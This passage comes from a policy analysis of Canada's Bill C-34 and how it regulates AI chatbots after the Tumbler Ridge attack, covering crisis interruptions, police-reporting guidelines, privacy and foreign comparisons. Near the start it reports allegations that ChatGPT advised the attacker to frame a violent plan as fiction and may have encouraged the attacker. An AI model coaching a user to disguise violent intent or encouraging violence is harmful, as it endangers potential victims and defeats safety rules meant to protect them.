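The trigger is narrower for violence than for suicide, because suicidal thoughts are enough but a user who writes about killing others must express an intention to do it. Jesse Van Rootselaar reportedly described scenarios involving gun violence in June 2025, but the rule would not have applied unless she also wrote that she meant to carry one out. The rule could also miss a user who presents a plan as fiction, which ChatGPT allegedly advised Van Rootselaar to do, according to *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026), from The Canadian Press.

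A needless interruption can do some harm too. Someone using the chatbot to calm down could lose the conversation while it was helping, and the bill does not specify whether the chatbot may resume it. Suitable crisis services may also be hard to find. Canada's national helpline, 9-8-8, is for people thinking about suicide, and someone who wants to kill a classmate needs a different kind of help.

Other provisions concern what the chatbot writes. Its maker must take adequate measures to reduce the risk that it will incite violence, encourage users to kill or seriously injure anyone, or manipulate them into an emotional attachment that isolates them from other people. If ChatGPT encouraged the Tumbler Ridge attacker, as reports allege, these duties might have helped more than the interruption rule. They also don't require anyone to judge how dangerous a user is.

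### When to call the police

The bill tells the Commission to issue guidelines on when a company "should" notify the RCMP and what information to provide, but it doesn't require companies to report dangerous users. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This is much broader than OpenAI's "imminent and credible" risk, because it requires only suspicion and the risk need not be imminent. The Commission could recommend reporting only some of these cases, and it would have to consult the RCMP and the federal privacy commissioner first.

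If such a guideline had covered Van Rootselaar's messages in June 2025, OpenAI's managers could still have legally decided not to notify the police. But it would have been harder for them to keep their threshold for doing so private. Each company must give the Commission a digital safety plan that sets out its criteria for notifying the police, "if any," along with the number of notifications, the agencies it notified and the circumstances. A company with no criteria can state that it has none.

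The company must also publish the plan. The published version must leave out the circumstances of each notification and anything that could harm a criminal investigation, and it may leave out confidential technical information. A company might argue that its detailed criteria count as confidential technical information, for example because users who read a rule could evade it.

Canadians would probably still learn how many users each company had reported. Geist (2026) recommended something close to this in March, when he argued for starting with transparency. But to judge a company's threshold for reporting, outsiders would also need to know what the police found and how many users the company banned for violence without reporting them, and the plan does not have to include either.

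The government could make reporting compulsory later. A minister must begin a review within three years of the relevant section taking effect, and recommend whether to create a duty to notify the police. Collecting evidence first is sensible, but the bill requires only part of the evidence needed. The review must analyse how well companies' voluntary measures ensure that dangerous content reaches the police. It does not have to count the harmless people whom companies reported, so it could easily detect under-reporting but miss over-reporting.

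The review would also come late. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) quotes a Conservative MP who told the House that, by the government's own estimates, the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start work. A recommendation might not reach Parliament until the early 2030s.

The Commission might be able to act sooner, because the bill lets it regulate what else companies must do when a user expresses an intention to kill. Such a regulation could arguably require companies to call the police. The planned review suggests that the drafters did not intend this, but the wording does not rule it out.

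### Monitoring and penalties

The bill does not require companies to search their services for harmful content, though regulations may require them to block uploads of child sexual abuse material. But a chatbot can interrupt a user who announces a killing only if software detects the announcement, so in practice the interruption rule requires automatic checks of every conversation.

The bill does not require an employee to read users' conversations. A chatbot has to process each message to answer it, so even a service whose staff cannot see conversations could in principle comply. The company would have to keep records showing that it followed the law, and the bill leaves their details to regulations.

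The maximum penalty for a violation is C$10 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Each day a violation continues counts as another violation. Defying the Commission's orders or making false statements to it is an offence, with fines of up to C$20 million or 5 percent of revenue. A company can defend itself by showing that it took proper care to avoid the violation.

None of these penalties applies merely because a company ignored a guideline and did not call the police.

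### Why private chats are covered and private messages are not

The bill exempts private messages from the duties on social media companies, defining them as messages sent to a limited number of people chosen by the sender. It has no such exemption for conversations with a chatbot. Canada's earlier online harms bill also exempted private communications. Geist, quoted in Freezenet's *Canadian Government Considers Expanding Online Harms Bill to Include AI*, pointed out that the exemption was deliberate and saw it as a reason not to extend that law to chatbots.

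Bill C-34 gives no reason for the difference, but two are likely. The first is that almost every chatbot conversation is private, so the same exclusion would have left the chatbot rules with almost nothing to cover. The second is that the company's own system writes half of each conversation, while a private message passes between people. The second reason is a good one for regulating ChatGPT's replies but a weaker one for regulating how OpenAI responds to a user's words, because people who type their thoughts to a machine may expect as much privacy as people who send them to a friend.

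In the Tumbler Ridge case, the bill's duties would not have applied to Van Rootselaar's alleged Discord messages to James Bryant, because they were private. Yet those messages were apparently much more explicit than anything OpenAI says it saw in June 2025.

Chatbot users would also have fewer protections in some respects. The bill exempts social media companies from taking measures against harmful content if those measures would unreasonably or disproportionately limit users' expression. The chatbot duties have no such exemption, though the Commission must consider free expression and privacy when it writes regulations and guidelines.

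If a social media company removes a user's post as an intimate image shared without consent, the user can contest the decision and ask for another review. A user whom a company reports to the police as a possible killer has no similar right, on social media or chatbots. When a social media company tells a user what it did about a flagged post, it must not mention a police report. This rule has no end date, so although secrecy makes sense during an investigation, a user might never hear of the report from the company, even after being cleared by the police.

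The Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, Canada's main privacy law for businesses, partly fills the gap. It allows a company to disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, but the company must tell the person whose information it disclosed in writing without delay. A vaguer risk might not count as an emergency. Bill C-34 adds no protection for companies that report in good faith, so a company that followed a broad guideline might still face a privacy complaint. David Eby wanted a legal threshold partly to remove that worry.

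### Objections from both sides

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it lacked the requirement her province had asked for, that AI companies report violent content to the police. The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reported that Miller had told her the government wanted guidelines to set out companies' responsibility. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the founder of AI Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step and said its effect would depend on the details, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (2026).

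The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (2026), a civil liberties group that opposes the bill, raised the opposite objection. Its vice-president, Luke Neilson, argued in *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an Epoch Times article, that companies would have to monitor everything to find the conversations they must interrupt. He expected that unclear duties and large fines would push companies to send "false positives" to the police, and that people would stop asking chatbots about subjects such as crime, extremism and mental health.

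Neilson is right that software would have to check every conversation. But the interruption rule directs the user to a crisis service without sending the service anything the user wrote, so he is wrong that it makes companies refer conversations to crisis services, which he thought might include the RCMP. A company also could not be fined simply for failing to call the police, which weakens his argument about fines.

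Companies could still feel pressure to report users, because a guideline they may legally ignore could become evidence against them if a user they had not reported killed someone. Robert Diab, the law professor who had doubted that chatbot makers could predict violence, told The Canadian Press in September that the bill would make such cases easier to argue because it would establish legal responsibilities for AI companies. He was referring mainly to the duty to stop chatbots from encouraging violence, but lawyers would probably use the police guidelines in the same way. A company that expected lawsuits over missed attackers, but few over mistaken reports, would have good reason to report more people.

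That month, after journalists published some of Van Rootselaar's conversations, Sharma also asked for changes to the Criminal Code that would give AI companies "a clear line to accountability." Justice Minister Sean Fraser's office replied that criminal law was already "technology-neutral" and pointed to Bill C-34. Diab also thought that existing offences, together with the bill, would be enough. Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that autumn but didn't make clear whether he meant this bill or another.

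### The Charter and the committee hearings

On October 19 the justice minister tabled a statement on how the bill might affect rights under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists freedom of expression, liberty, equality, the rights of people charged with offences, and protection from unreasonable search and seizure. The department publishes such statements to inform debate, not as legal opinions on whether a bill is constitutional.

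The protection from unreasonable searches matters most for police referrals. In *R. v. Cole* (2012), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the police needed a warrant to search a teacher's work laptop, even though the school board had handed it over. A user might make the same objection if police read ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI had volunteered. The police would have a good justification in a real emergency, but a weaker one if a guideline had encouraged the company to report a distant or uncertain risk.

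The House of Commons heritage committee began hearings in November. Miller appeared on December 1 and mentioned Tumbler Ridge, but most of the argument was about other parts of the bill, especially a ban on social media accounts for under-16s. Geist (2026), in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, told the committee to remove the ban. He also counted 50 key decisions that the bill leaves for later, 19 to be made by the cabinet and 31 by a Commission that does not yet exist.

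*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (Law, 2026) reported on December 5 that one day of public testimony remained and that the committee would turn to amendments in the new year. Emily Laidlaw wanted the age ban to wait until the Commission could assess companies' safety plans, and the bill to require those plans to deal with addictive design. Conservatives wanted a stricter definition of hate speech. Miller was interested in covering large gaming platforms such as Roblox, which Van Rootselaar had used. None of the amendments Law described would require companies to report threats to the police. The Liberals have a majority, so the bill could well pass without settling whether companies must do so.

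### Rules in other countries

Britain has concentrated on what chatbots show their users. Its Online Safety Act already covers some chatbots, such as those that work as search engines or operate inside social media apps. But a chatbot that talks only to its user and does not search multiple websites can fall outside the Act, according to the regulator, Ofcom. Ofcom also acknowledged that it lacked the powers to act against a tool in the chatbot Grok that made fake nude images. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the government planned to seek the power to make chatbots outside the Act "protect their users from illegal content." By late May 2026, new Acts had given ministers the power to extend the Online Safety Act through regulations, according to another law firm, Stephenson Harwood.

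A duty to protect users from illegal content would not by itself require a company to protect other people from a user, but it could lead to more monitoring than Canada's bill would. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to look for the most serious kinds of illegal content before users encounter it, and ministers might apply the same duty to chatbots. In a September statement recorded in Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026), Lisa Nandy, the minister responsible, presented the government's next steps as a way to protect children.

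Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, has used its existing powers to question chatbot companies. Its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* describes notices sent in October 2025 to Character.AI and three other companion services, asking how they protected children. Companies can face penalties of up to A$49.5 million, according to MinterEllison's *eSafety Commissioner issues notices to 4 AI companies*. In November 2026 the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee reported on the *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026*, which would add a general duty of care and require risk assessments.

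Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act may already require chatbot makers to report suspected threats to life. However, *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, 2025) describes chatbots as being in a "regulatory grey zone" under the Act.

Some US states have rules on how companion chatbots must respond to suicidal users. California's law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, requires companies to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and later to report how often they do so. New York's law has a similar requirement. Neither law requires a company to tell the police about a user who threatens someone else.

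The laws of Canada, the EU and California specify what a company must do about an individual user, so they are the easiest to compare.

| | Canada's Bill C-34 | EU Article 18, if it covers chatbots | California's companion chatbot law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | User expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to harm themselves or others | Company suspects a crime that threatens life or safety | User expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
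| Required response | Interrupt and direct the user to a crisis service | Report to the authorities | Refer the user to a crisis service |
| Recipient of a report about the user | RCMP, if the company chooses to report | Police or courts | None |
| Duty to monitor | No duty to search, but software must recognise a stated intention | No general duty | No express duty, but software must recognise signs of suicide risk |
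| Protection for good-faith reports | None in the bill | None in the article | No reports required |
| Protection for users wrongly reported | None in the bill | None in the article | No reports required |

The missing protections in Bill C-34 would matter much more if the later review led Canada to make reports compulsory. A company could then face a fine for not reporting a user, while a user it wrongly reported would still have no right under the bill to see or correct the report.
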